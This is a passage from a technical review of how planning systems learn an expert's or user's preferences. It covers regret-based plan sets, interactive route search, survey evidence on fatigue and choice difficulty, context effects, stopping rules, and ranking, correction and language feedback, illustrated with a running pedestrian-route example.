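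The 2011 article compares several ways to build a set of up to ten plans. Sampling draws ten weights from the assumed distribution and looks for the best plan for each. But many weights can give the same plan. In the article's example of seven plans, two-thirds of the weights select the same one. The hybrid method therefore starts with three sampled weights and then searches for further plans that improve the set as a whole.

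Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods on 60 benchmark planning problems involving flights, deliveries and depots, with ten minutes for each problem. With all weights equally likely, the hybrid scored better than sampling on 37 problems and worse on 17. It often scored worse on the largest problems, where finding the first three plans took most of the time. A planner that looked for varied sequences of actions without considering the weights scored worse than sampling on 56 problems and worse than the hybrid on 57, so even a rough idea of what the user wants was more useful than variety alone. No users took part, and the score is based on the assumption that users' costs are weighted sums.

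### Choosing a set by its worst case

A set of plans with a good average can still be poor for an expert with unusual weights. In *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Wilde and colleagues (2024) instead try to keep the largest regret across all weights small. For given weights, regret is the cost of the best plan in the set minus the lowest cost of any plan.

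Calculating it exactly would mean finding the best plan for every possible set of weights. Botros and colleagues avoid this with a geometric fact. On a graph of cost against w, each route is a straight line, so the lowest cost of any route forms a curve that never bends upwards. If the program has found the lowest cost at two values of w, the true curve between them can't fall below the straight line that joins those two points. The regret at any value in between is therefore at most the cost of the cheapest route already in the set minus the height of that line. The algorithm uses this limit as follows:

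1. Find the best plan at each extreme of the weights.
2. For each interval between neighbouring weights, find the point where the limit on regret is largest. With two features, this is where the plans at the two ends cost the same.
3. Take the largest of these limits, find the best plan for the weights at that point and add it to the set. This splits the interval in two.
4. Repeat until the set has the intended size or the largest limit is low enough.

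With more features, the intervals become triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and a small linear program finds the point. For a walker whose w could be anything from 0 to 500, the algorithm would begin like this:

| Routes in the set | Largest limit on regret, in metres | At w = | Route found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| [568, 8], [1335, 2] | 571 | 128 | [703, 4] |
| The same and [703, 4] | 186 | 316 | [928, 3] |
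| The same and [928, 3] | 99 | 34 | [603, 5] |
| The same and [603, 5] | 47 | 225 | None that is new |

After five samples, the program can guarantee that no walker loses more than 47 metres. The largest actual loss is less than 6 metres, for a walker with w near 12 who would prefer one of the two missing routes. Sampling w at five evenly spaced values from 0 to 500 would find only four different routes. It would miss [603, 5], and a walker with w near 34 would lose 66 metres.

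For problems with a finite number of plans, the regret eventually reaches zero. Botros and colleagues state that the number of samples this takes is at most the number of plans that are best for some weights, which is seven in this example. It actually takes ten, because three samples only confirm a value at which the best route changes. In each case, the guarantee covers only weighted sums. If the four-crossing route were 800 metres long, the algorithm would never find it, and its limit on regret wouldn't apply to a walker who wanted that route.

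In simulations of a vehicle with a limited turning circle, the plans traded a short path against a smooth ride. Three samples chosen by the algorithm did about as well as ten evenly spread ones, and with 20 its regret was practically zero. The algorithm needs a planner that finds the true optimum. On a routing problem with 20 vehicles and only an approximate solver, the original version stopped improving after three steps, and a modified version that reused the best plans found so far did much better. Another version accounts for how likely different weights are, so it can concentrate on those that earlier answers have left plausible.

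Botros and colleagues also tested whether a better set of plans speeds up learning. In tests with four features, simulated users answered ten questions without errors. The final plan was closer to optimal with options from the regret-based set than with options from random weights, whether the program chose its questions at random or by regret. With random weights, learning sometimes stopped because the set contained no plan close to what the user wanted. Enlarging either set slowed learning slightly. Botros and colleagues have not tested the method with people.

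### Computing the front first or searching while asking

Zintgraf and colleagues compute the whole Pareto front before the first question. Their program then models the user's preferences with a Gaussian process and asks her to compare her favourite plan so far with a new one from the front. It picks the new plan by *expected improvement*, the average amount by which that plan would beat the favourite, counting zero whenever it would not. A plan that is probably a little worse can therefore be worth showing if its value is very uncertain. The program uses this rule to find a better plan, rather than to learn the cost function everywhere as it would with information gain.

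This approach suited the traffic experts because the simulations had already produced all the settings. A walker who wants to leave now, however, may not want to wait for the complete front to be computed. Speziali and colleagues therefore developed PG-IPRO, an algorithm that computes routes while it questions the user. Its user interaction follows a design that the City of Amsterdam and its partners based on interviews with people with limited mobility and then checked with users.

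PG-IPRO first finds the best possible value of each feature and estimates the worst, which gives a box that should contain every route on the front. It shows the user a first route and then repeats these steps:

1. The user says which feature she would like to improve, or which one she would be willing to relax.
2. The algorithm picks a target in an unexplored part of the box where that feature would be better.
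3. It searches for a Pareto-optimal route that beats the target on every feature. If it finds none, it reports that it can't improve the route further in that direction.
4. The user compares the new route with her favourite so far and keeps the one she prefers.
5. The algorithm rules out the parts of the box that can no longer contain a Pareto-optimal route.

Suppose a walker with w = 50 first sees [568, 8] and asks for fewer crossings. The search might return [703, 4], which she prefers. No route can now be better than [703, 4] on both features, and any route worse on both is useless, so the algorithm can ignore those two parts of the box. If she then asks for a shorter route, the search might find [603, 5], her best route, without computing [928, 3].

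The target in step 2 determines how far each search moves. Choosing the target closest to the current route would produce small changes, such as from eight crossings to seven. In their experiments, Speziali and colleagues chose the target closest to the midpoint between the current route and the best route for the chosen feature, so that a user who will answer only a few questions sees larger changes.

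Speziali and colleagues compared PG-IPRO with the Gaussian process method of Zintgraf and colleagues in two experiments. The first used two artificial fronts with 30 plans each, one convex and one not, and 300 simulated users who answered up to 15 rounds of questions. The second used the seven Amsterdam routes, with 50 simulated users and up to six rounds. In both experiments, PG-IPRO found better plans in the first few rounds, and the Gaussian process method later matched or nearly matched it. PG-IPRO took 4.7 seconds on average to compute a route, while computing the full front took 70 seconds.

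The early advantage is partly due to the answers PG-IPRO gets. In each round, its users say which feature to improve and also compare two routes, whereas the Gaussian process receives only a comparison. Knowing that someone wants fewer crossings rules out half the possible directions. But a real user has to choose which feature to improve, and she may not know what she is willing to give up for that improvement until she sees the new route. The difference in waiting time doesn't depend on this extra answer. A user who stops after three new routes has waited about 14 seconds in total, and the time saved would be greater in a larger street network with a longer Pareto front.

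PG-IPRO looks for one good plan and does not estimate a cost function, so the walker has to start again on her next trip. Her earlier answers could still help then. If she made no mistakes, picking [703, 4] over [568, 8] means that her w is above about 34, and picking [603, 5] over [703, 4] means that it is below 100. After she sets off, a program could pass both comparisons to a Bayesian model and use the result to choose the first route it shows her next time. For a mission planner who will solve hundreds of similar problems, reusable weights are more useful than a quick answer to the first one, so it makes sense to compute a representative set of plans beforehand and choose questions that narrow the range of possible weights.

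## How much an expert can be asked

An expert may find a comparison too hard to judge reliably, her answers may get worse during the session, or she may stop before the program has learned enough. Much of the evidence on these problems comes from discrete-choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between options, such as two medical treatments, described by a few features. Economists usually analyse the answers with some form of the logistic choice model, so they measure consistency by the same β. However, most respondents are patients or members of the public, who have less practice with such choices than a mission planner has with missions.

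### What makes a comparison hard

Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults to five versions of an online survey. Each version had 21 choices between two health states, described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. In three versions, the two options had the same level on three of the five features, so people only had to compare the other two. Two versions used darker shades of purple for worse levels, and one highlighted the features that differed.

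| Version | Dropped out during the choices | Consistency (plain version = 1) | "I could easily choose", out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.7% | 1 | 3.9 |
| Purple shading | 9.8% | 1.01 | 4.1 |
| Three features equal | 9.6% | 1.33 | 4.4 |
| Three features equal, differences highlighted | 8.2% | 1.64 | 4.2 |
| Three features equal, purple shading | 7.3% | 1.67 | 4.4 |

Someone who picks the better of two options 75 percent of the time in the plain version would pick it 81 percent of the time when the two options match on three features, and 86 percent of the time when purple shading is also added. Shading alone kept more people in the survey but did not make their answers more consistent.

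A planner's choice between two missions gives no information about the weight of a feature that is equal in both, such as lateness. Jonker and colleagues suspect that three equal features out of five may be more than ideal.

A question can be worth asking even if the expert answers it less consistently. For the Amsterdam walker, with four equally likely values of w and β = 0.01, the choice between [568, 8] and [1335, 2] provides 0.79 bits of information about w. If such a large trade-off made her a quarter less consistent, which is roughly the gap between the plain version and the one with three equal features, the question would still provide 0.72 bits. Her β would have to fall by about two-thirds before the smaller trade-off between [603, 5] and [928, 3] became just as informative. But the program must use the lower β for such questions, or it will give her answers too much weight.

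Plans that are too similar are also hard to compare, which is partly why participants in the trial by Bıyık and colleagues found the information-gain questions easier. With video clips, people may not notice the differences. In *FARPLS* (2024), Lyu, Das and colleagues had 12 people compare 36 pairs of clips of a robot arm moving a can into a bin, and then interviewed them. Participants missed small collisions and didn't know what was normal for the robot. One thought at first that the robot must never knock a can over, because it couldn't grasp a fallen one. He changed his priorities after seeing it do so.

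Lyu and colleagues built an interface called FARPLS in response. It marks key moments such as collisions and shows how unusual each clip's most extreme feature is. It starts with clips that differ widely and regularly repeats an earlier pair to check whether the person is still paying attention. In the main trial, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used a plain interface. Each participant judged 105 pairs and 10 repeats.

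People gave the same answer to a repeated pair 89 percent of the time with FARPLS and 79 percent with the plain interface. If they judged the pair afresh each time and all pairs were equally hard, they picked the better clip about 94 percent of the time with FARPLS and 88 percent without it. Under the same assumptions, an answer can carry at most 0.68 bits with FARPLS and 0.47 bits without it. But people also took longer with FARPLS, about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. That is 43 percent more information for 39 percent more time, so FARPLS hardly improves the information per minute. It helps mainly when the number of questions is limited or each new plan takes a long time to compute.

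The two groups did not differ significantly in how mentally demanding they found the task, and the FARPLS group found it less boring. The trial doesn't show which part of the interface helped. Some of the extra agreement may have come from the display drawing people's attention to the same feature both times, whether or not they cared about it most.

Of the 21 people with the plain interface, 18 had not considered the robot's power use, 14 the contact force and 8 the orientation of the can. Power use and contact force are hard or impossible to see in a video. Yet both groups gave almost the same rating when asked whether they might have overlooked something, and they were about equally confident in their answers. Asking an expert how sure she is may therefore not reveal that she has missed a feature.

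The clips lasted about eight seconds at most, because Lyu and colleagues left out longer human demonstrations. They did not test how length affects errors. An air cargo mission lasts for hours, so a planner has to judge it from a summary, and she can't weigh anything the summary leaves out.

### People who ignore some of the features

People can make a hard choice easier by looking at only one or two features. In the survey behind *Japanese value set for the Functional Assessment of Cancer Therapy Eight Dimension*, 67 percent of respondents found it difficult or very difficult to choose between two health states. When asked about their strategy, 18 percent said they had focused on just a few aspects, and 44 percent said they had focused on those the survey highlighted in yellow.

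According to *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, people with less education or less understanding of health information are more likely to base their choices on one or two features. The researchers simplified the choices by making some features equal and using colour. Even so, the share of patients who found the questionnaire difficult ranged from 8 percent in Hungary to 35 percent in Norway.

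Suppose a walker with w = 50 stops weighing metres against crossings and always picks the route with fewer crossings. She takes [928, 3] over [603, 5], then [1335, 2] over [928, 3], and the program infers that w is probably above 407. More answers of this kind would not correct the estimate, because her errors all push it upward. Repeating the questions would not expose the errors, because she would give the same answers each time.

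Some surveys include a question with a dominated option to check that people are paying attention. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* describes a question in which one treatment was better on every feature. Such a question catches people who answer at random, but someone who looks at only one feature would still pass. A better test for the walker is an extreme trade-off. If she says she would walk an extra 3,000 metres to avoid one crossing, she is probably ignoring length.

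Survey designers also limit how much people have to read. Studies of lung cancer treatment typically use four to seven features, according to *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*. When more features matter, each question can cover a subset of them. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* describes a survey with 14 features that shows four at a time. The diabetes survey varied five of its eight features in each question. It kept the other three the same for every treatment and listed them above the options.

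Researchers can make treatments differ on only a few features because they invent the treatments. Real missions usually differ on most features at once, and hiding some of the differences would change what the planner is judging. A program could instead look for pairs of plans that nearly match on most features. At least two features must differ, or one plan would dominate the other.

### Practice and fatigue

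Many researchers keep surveys short because they expect tired people to make more mistakes. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, trace much of this concern to a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which people made up to 16 choices and became significantly less consistent as they went on. That result came from a single data set, and later studies disagree:

- Caussade and colleagues found that answers improved over the first nine choices and then got worse.
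- Bateman and colleagues found that the last of 16 answers was the most reliable.
- Bech and colleagues found that people who made 17 choices were slightly less consistent than people who made five, but people who made nine were more consistent than either group.
- Savage and Waldman found a decline among people who answered online but not among those who answered by post.

Hess and colleagues then analysed several surveys from different countries, with up to 16 choices per person. Each survey's questions came in random order, so the effect of harder questions at the end could not be mistaken for fatigue. Consistency varied a little from question to question but did not decline overall. The relative weights people gave to the features also changed during the surveys, perhaps because people were still working out what they wanted. That is a problem for a program that assumes fixed weights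 and counts the first answer as much as the last.

Jonker and colleagues found no fatigue over 21 choices either. Instead, people needed practice in the two versions without equal features, where the first three answers were 17 to 20 percent less consistent than that version's average. There was no such effect in the versions with equal features. The survey broke up the choices with a few background questions after the seventh and fourteenth. The people who might have tired most had also already left. Of the 296 who dropped out during the choices, more than half did so in the first three.

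Averages can also hide differences between people. *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) analysed a survey about protecting rare fish in an Irish lake and its rivers. It divided each person's choices into early, middle and late phases, and estimated how many people changed between phases. About two-thirds kept the same preferences and chose equally consistently throughout. Most of the others seemed to learn in the early phase and tire in the late one. A program that questions a single expert can't tell in advance which group she belongs to.

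*Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, concludes that errors and dropouts may increase as the number of choices approaches or exceeds 20, and suggests starting with practice questions. Fifteen questions should therefore be manageable for most people if each is reasonably clear, though they may not enjoy answering them. One participant interviewed by Lyu and colleagues called comparing 36 pairs of robot clips "incredibly tedious".

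Response times don't help much in detecting fatigue. *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states* reports times for eight versions of a survey with 13 choices and more than 6,000 respondents. The median time fell from 72 to 120 seconds for the first choice to 13 to 21 for the second and 10 to 15 for the last. People may have sped up because they had learned the format or because they had stopped reading carefully, and both would produce the same times.

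An increase in mistakes is also hard to interpret when a program chooses the questions, because the plans it offers tend to get closer in cost as it learns. With β = 0.01, a walker with w = 50 has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake when choosing between [568, 8] and [1335, 2]. If the program later offers [603, 5] and [703, 4], the chance is 38 percent, even if she is as alert as at the start.

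Repeating a few early questions at the end gives a fairer comparison, but so few repeats can easily mislead. In the FARPLS trial, the average user of the plain interface agreed with herself 79 percent of the time. Someone that consistent has a 49 percent chance of repeating all three of her answers if asked three questions again. It may be more useful to treat the first two or three questions as practice and have the program assume a lower β for those answers.

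### When a third plan changes the choice

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, give an example of two trips, one to Paris and one to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 percent of people choose Paris and 30 percent London. The travel agent then adds the same London trip without free coffee. Hardly anyone should want it, but the share who choose London with free coffee might rise to 40 percent. Psychologists have observed such context effects in many kinds of choice, both in group averages and within individuals.

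The logistic model can't produce this result. With several options, it gives each one a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). The ratio between the two original trips is therefore

P(Paris) / P(London with coffee) = exp(β × (cost of London with coffee − cost of Paris))

This formula does not include the third trip, so the ratio stays at 70 to 30. Anyone who picks the third trip reduces both other shares, so London with free coffee must fall below 30 percent.

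De Peuter and colleagues use a model by Howes and colleagues in which such choices can be rational. It assumes that a person can't work out exactly how good each option is, and has two kinds of imperfect evidence:

1. A rough overall estimate of each option's value, which equals the true value plus a normally distributed error.
2. A comparison of every pair of options on every feature, which shows whether one is higher, lower or about the same. Each comparison has a small chance of being replaced by a random result.

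The person combines this evidence and picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose the walker is choosing between [586, 6], [703, 4] and the dominated route [650, 6]. She finds it hard to weigh metres against crossings, but she can easily see that [586, 6] is better than [650, 6]. A route that beats another is more likely to be a good one, so this raises her opinion of [586, 6]. She has no equally clear evidence in favour of [703, 4]. A program that uses the logistic model would infer from her choice of [586, 6] that she minds crossings less than she does.

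Calculating the probability of each choice exactly would take too long, so De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks to approximate it. The first estimates the expected values from the imperfect evidence, and the second predicts the choice. They call this model CRCS. In a second version, LC-CRCS, the weights shift with the average features of the options shown, as in the earlier Linear Context Logit model. For instance, crossings might matter more to the walker when every route shown has many of them.

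The table compares how well the models predicted choices that they had not seen. Lower numbers are better.

| Choices between | Options shown | Logistic | Linear Context Logit | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts (which is more compact) | 2 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 6 | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 3 | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

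LC-CRCS was significantly better than the older models on three of the four data sets. On the cars data, which had 21 features, the Linear Context Logit did best, although its lead over CRCS was not significant. De Peuter and colleagues suggest that there were too few sets of cars to train the first network properly. LC-CRCS improved on the logistic model's scores by only 1 to 6 percent.

The difference was much larger in a test of the learned preferences themselves. Other participants in the district study had ranked six sets of districts by compactness. The preferences learned with the logistic model put about 58 percent of the pairs in the same order as these rankings, compared with 64 percent for the Linear Context Logit, 76 percent for LC-CRCS and 81 percent for CRCS. This matters because a planner uses the learned cost function, not the predicted choices. However, the test covered only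 six rankings, and the newer models needed extra assumptions about plausible parameter values to do well on it.

The district choices had only two options each, so a more realistic choice model may be useful even for pairwise queries. One question can also influence the answer to the next, as Campbell and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. A walker who has just seen [650, 6] may still find [586, 6] more attractive because of it. Offering only Pareto-optimal plans removes dominated options but not other context effects. For instance, people often favour a compromise between two extremes, and this can happen when all three options are Pareto-optimal.

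CRCS also worked with few answers. De Peuter and colleagues took the recorded choices of 75 people from the rental study and had each model select 25 of each person's choices by information gain, as if questioning them. From the first answer onwards, both new models predicted the remaining choices better than the older models did. But each property had only two features, its rent and what the participant thought it was worth. With eight features, a model would have to learn more weights from the same 25 answers. The walker's program would also need many sets of routes to train its networks before it could be used. The networks accept only a fixed number of options, so a program that sometimes shows two plans and sometimes three would need two versions of them.

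### When to stop asking

Speziali and colleagues report that the people with limited mobility interviewed for the Amsterdam route planner were unwilling to interact with the system more than a couple of times and would often just take a satisfactory route. The paper gives no figures. Because of this finding, the researchers judge their algorithm mainly by how much it improves the route in the first few rounds and how quickly it responds.

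Professionals can also lose patience with choice questions. In *Investigating the complementary value of discrete choice experiments*, van Helvoort-Postulart, van der Weijden and colleagues (2009) sent a questionnaire to 1,713 Dutch anaesthesiologists, cancer surgeons and breast care nurses. It asked what would help or hinder a move to day surgery for breast cancer, and included 14 choices between two sets of hospital circumstances, with 17 features in all. Only 174 people replied, and 18 of them skipped the choices. Forty-seven percent of respondents considered the method inappropriate, calling it too difficult and too time-consuming. The questionnaire had several other parts, which may also have contributed to the low response rate.

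The two Amsterdam traffic experts questioned by Zintgraf and colleagues took only 7 to 11 seconds per comparison, with 11 features. This may be partly because every comparison included their favourite option so far, which left only one new setting to read. A program could do the same when the expert's time is limited, although it would have fewer pairs to choose from.

Bıyık and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop. They give each question a cost, which can depend on how long it takes to answer, how many similar questions the expert has already seen or how hard it is to interpret. The program looks for the question with the highest value of

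information gain − cost

and stops if this value is negative. The proof relies on the fact that answers partly repeat one another. On average, a question provides no more information after other answers than it would provide now. If the program asks k more questions, fixed in advance, then

total gain − total cost ≤ k × (gain of the best question now − its cost)

If the right-hand side is negative for one question, it is negative for any number of them, so no such series is worth asking.

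Suppose we count the walker's effort in answering each question as 0.3 bits, so the program asks a question only if its gain is larger than that. The first question, a choice between [568, 8] and [1335, 2], has a gain of 0.79 bits, so the program asks it. She picks [1335, 2]. The next question, between [586, 6] and [1335, 2], has a gain of 0.60 bits, and she picks [586, 6]. Now w = 150 has a probability of 97 percent. The program stops because the remaining uncertainty is 0.24 bits, so no question can have a gain above 0.3.

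Bıyık and colleagues state that stopping is optimal exactly when the best value is negative, but their proof doesn't cover programs that choose later questions based on earlier answers. Suppose there are four possible sets of weights, with probabilities of 0.16, 0.16, 0.34 and 0.34, and the expert makes no mistakes. One question separates the first two sets from the last two and provides 0.90 bits. Each of the other questions singles out one set and provides at most 0.92 bits. If a question costs 0.94 bits, following the rule means stopping immediately. But asking the first question, then one that separates the two remaining sets, would provide 1.90 bits at a cost of 1.88. Stopping loses only about 0.02 bits here, and the rule is still a reasonable approximation.

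It is much harder to decide how many bits a minute of the expert's time is worth. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues used the formula

cost = ε − largest difference in a feature + second-largest difference

This treats a question as less of a burden if the plans differ mainly on one feature, since such a question may be easier to interpret. The researchers set ε by simulating 100 users and finding the value that would make the program stop once its estimate had levelled off. With 100 new simulated users, the program then stopped close to the best point in all four tasks. These results show that the stopping rule works once someone has chosen a sensible ε. But ε was chosen from the learning curves of simulated users, so it doesn't reflect how much a real person minds answering.

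A program shouldn't value every bit of information about the weights equally, because some of it doesn't change the plan. It could instead estimate how much a question would reduce the expected cost of the final plan. With the walker's four equally likely values of w, recommending [703, 4] without asking any questions gives an average cost of 1,213 metres. Knowing her w exactly would reduce this to 1,157, so questions can save her at most the equivalent of 56 metres on average. Asking her to choose between [568, 8] and [1335, 2] saves 36 of those metres, so any further questions can save at most 20.

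At a walking speed of one metre per second, the first question saves about 36 seconds and all later ones together save at most 20. If a question takes 15 seconds to answer, she should answer one or perhaps two. These figures depend on the four assumed values of w, but the people interviewed in Amsterdam seem to have had good reason not to want a long session. If she uses the same weights for 100 similar trips, the first question saves her about an hour in total, and a longer session makes sense.

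A mission planner's employer could make the same calculation in money if one of the features has a known price, as flying hours do. Another question is worth asking if the expected saving per mission, multiplied by the number of missions, exceeds the cost of the planner's time. However, this estimate comes from the same posterior as the weights. If β is set too high, the posterior will narrow too quickly, and the program will underestimate what another answer could save and stop asking too early.

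## Answers that say more than a choice between two

A choice between two plans provides at most one bit of information. Answers with more possibilities can provide more:

| Form of answer | Possible answers | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two plans | 2 | 1 |
| Better of two, or "about equal" | 3 | 1.6 |
| Best of four plans | 4 | 2 |
| Ranking of three plans | 6 | 2.6 |
| Ranking of four plans | 24 | 4.6 |

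Most answers provide much less information than these limits allow. As the Amsterdam walker's w increases from zero, any two of her routes swap places in her ranking at most once, at their break-even point. Four routes make six pairs, so if she makes no mistakes, she can rank them in at most seven of the 24 orders. Her ranking can therefore provide at most 2.8 bits about w. More features make more orders possible.

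### Rankings

The usual choice model for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, named after the statistician R. L. Plackett and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The expert picks the best plan from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. If a stands for exp(−β × cost(A)), and b, c and d for the same expression with the costs of plans B, C and D, the probability that she ranks them in the order A, B, C, D is

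a / (a + b + c + d) × b / (b + c + d) × c / (c + d)

With only two plans, this is the logistic choice model.

Suppose a walker with w = 50 and β = 0.01 ranks the plans [568, 8], [703, 4], [928, 3] and [1335, 2], which have costs of 968, 903, 1,078 and 1,435 for her. She correctly puts [703, 4] first with probability 0.59. If she does, she puts [568, 8] second with probability 0.75, and then [928, 3] ahead of [1335, 2] with probability 0.97. Her chance of ranking all four correctly is 0.43.

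A program could instead split the ranking of four plans into six pairwise answers, but it would count some evidence more than once. If the expert ranks A above B and B above C, her ranking of A above C adds nothing. The Plackett–Luce formula avoids this because it has only three factors. But it assumes that people fill the places from the top, and some may instead pick out the best and worst plans first, then sort the middle.

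If w is equally likely to be 10, 50, 150 or 300, ranking these four routes provides 1.07 bits of information about w on average. That is more than the 0.79 bits from the best single pairwise question, but less than the roughly 1.2 bits from two good ones chosen one after the other. Ranking a different set of four routes might provide somewhat more.

Ranking also takes more effort. Four plans can be ordered in 24 ways, and four yes-or-no comparisons can distinguish only 16 of them, so sorting the plans two at a time can take five comparisons. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, compared several forms of answer while testing a system called Active-MoSH. People choosing images took an average of 2.8 seconds to choose between two and 11.5 seconds to give a full ranking. At those speeds, the walker could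 answer two pairwise questions in about half the time of one ranking.

Rankings are more useful when each plan takes a long time to compute or study, because a ranking yields more comparisons per plan than a choice between two.

### Improved plans and demonstrations

An expert can also answer by changing the plan. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) let people correct a robot's proposed motion by clicking on a better one in a ranked list, pushing the robot's arm into a better position, or dragging a point of the path on a screen. The new motion only had to be slightly better than the old one.

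Each correction is a comparison in which the user supplied the better plan. If a program proposes [703, 4] and the walker redraws it as [603, 5], she has shown that her w is below 100, just as if she had chosen between the two. But she also decided which trade-off to test, and she can supply a better plan even when every plan on the program's list is bad.

Jain and colleagues measured regret as the average difference between the user's scores for the best motion and the motion the robot proposed. They proved that this regret falls at the same rate as for methods that learn from optimal demonstrations. In tests on 35 household tasks and 16 supermarket checkout tasks, users could train the robots in a few minutes with a few corrections.

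A program can also start from a demonstration, which is like a choice from all possible plans but usually much noisier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) used a β of 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. Even so, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons estimated the weights as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar lander task and 20 with a robot arm.

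Starting with three demonstrations instead of one improved the results for the lander but made them worse for the robot arm, where good demonstrations are harder to give.

Bıyık and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the arm did the task better after the second kind of training, which they also preferred. In some cases, training only on demonstrations taught the arm to avoid the obstacle so strongly that it never reached for the goal. Participants did not find the combined method significantly easier, partly because they had to wait about 45 seconds for each comparison.

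### Reasons and corrections in ordinary language

However many rankings it receives, the program cannot learn from them about a feature missing from its list, such as a park along the route, but the walker could describe that feature in one sentence.

Language can also help when several features could explain the same choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason for the choice to each comparison. The method represents each motion and the reason as lists of numbers, then splits the motion's list into a part that matches the reason and a remainder. In one version, it trains the reward so that the preferred motion scores higher on the matching part and the two motions score equally on the remainder.

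In one test, a simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours, a model trained on comparisons from two tasks predicted 60 percent of the choices correctly. Adding the reason "cube is larger" raised this to 82 percent, and accuracy was still 78 percent when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason. However, a program wrote all the reasons, and in this test they were always correct. A real expert may leave out part of her reason or not know it.

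In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the qualities they consider important, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two videos on each, instead of choosing the better video overall. For a task in which a robot put toast on a plate, people compared 295 pairs of videos and made 1,477 judgments under 41 labels. Across four real tasks, the resulting robots outperformed those from the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points.

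Each judgment took about half as long as an overall choice, because people could watch a pair of videos once and make several judgments. But making five judgments about a pair would take about two and a half times as long as making one overall choice.

These judgments also don't give the weights. If the walker reports that one route is shorter and the other has fewer crossings, she hasn't said how much farther she would walk to avoid a crossing. Torne and colleagues don't need this trade-off because their robot takes a separate target for each quality. A planner that minimizes a single cost still needs overall choices, so for that planner the method is mainly useful for discovering features.

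*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (MIT and New York University, 2026) describes FLEX, which uses spoken-style corrections to edit the feature list. Suppose a user tells a robot carrying coffee not to spill it on her laptop. A language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to distance from any electronic device, and drops features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

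In seven simulated navigation tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1 on a scale where 1 is the best possible path. Asking the language model to rewrite the feature list in one step gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99. Twelve people also typed their own corrections to a simulated robot arm. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than two methods that could only add or only remove features. But the researchers told participants which preference to teach, as in several earlier studies.

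FLEX also does not use what a correction implies about the weights. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" would change nothing if the laptop feature were already on the list. The language model relies on common sense, so it does badly with unusual preferences, which may be the reason to ask an expert in the first place.

Other methods do use language to learn the weights. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a person's physical corrections with what she says while making them. A language model estimates which features she means and how much their weights should change. In simulated driving and robot tasks, this reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70 percent compared with using physical corrections alone.

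*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) tested comments in which people ask a robot for more or less of something. Ten people gave 20 such comments and answered 20 pairwise questions, and they rated the comments better on every survey question. To comment, a person watches one motion instead of two. But people's ratings of the robot's best motion fell between the fifth comment and the tenth.

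### Adjusting targets and limits

With Active-MoSH, the expert sets numbers instead of choosing between plans. For each feature, she gives a target and a strict limit that no plan may exceed. Chen and colleagues developed it partly for brachytherapy, a treatment for cervical cancer in which clinicians place a radiation source inside the body, close to the tumour. A clinician might aim for a bladder dose below 513 centigrays and refuse anything above 601.

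Both numbers come from professional guidelines, so clinicians can state them without working out any weights. A number can also carry a lot of information. If a limit could be anywhere from 250 to 700 centigrays and the clinician's setting is accurate to about 10 centigrays, the setting distinguishes about 45 possibilities, or 5.5 bits.

The system turns each feature into a score that is 0 at the limit and rises steadily to 1 at the target. Beyond the target, the score rises a quarter as fast and eventually stops rising. For example, a bladder dose of 557 scores 0.5, and one of 425 scores 1.25. To compare whole plans, the system uses a version of the weighted maximum, so the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal matters most. It has to learn the weights and the expert's true targets and limits, because the targets and limits she sets may not be exactly the ones she wants.

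In each round, the expert sees a small set of Pareto-optimal plans and moves one target or limit. The system treats the new setting as a noisy measurement of the true one. It also infers a ranking of the plans by their closeness to the new setting and uses the Plackett–Luce model to update the weights. If she tightens a limit, plans that satisfy it rank above those that don't. If she changes nothing, the uncertainty in the current estimates decreases.

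The inferred ranking can be wrong. Suppose a walker with w = 300 sees [603, 5], [703, 4] and [928, 3], and lowers her limit from seven crossings to five because she hates crossings. She likes [928, 3] best and [603, 5] least, but the system would infer the opposite order because [603, 5] is closest to the new limit. If we apply that ranking to a weighted sum with the four usual values of w, the probability of w = 300 falls from 25 percent to 1 percent. She might still find [928, 3], because the new limit would rule out routes with more than five crossings and she could lower it again, but the learned weights would be wrong for her next trip.

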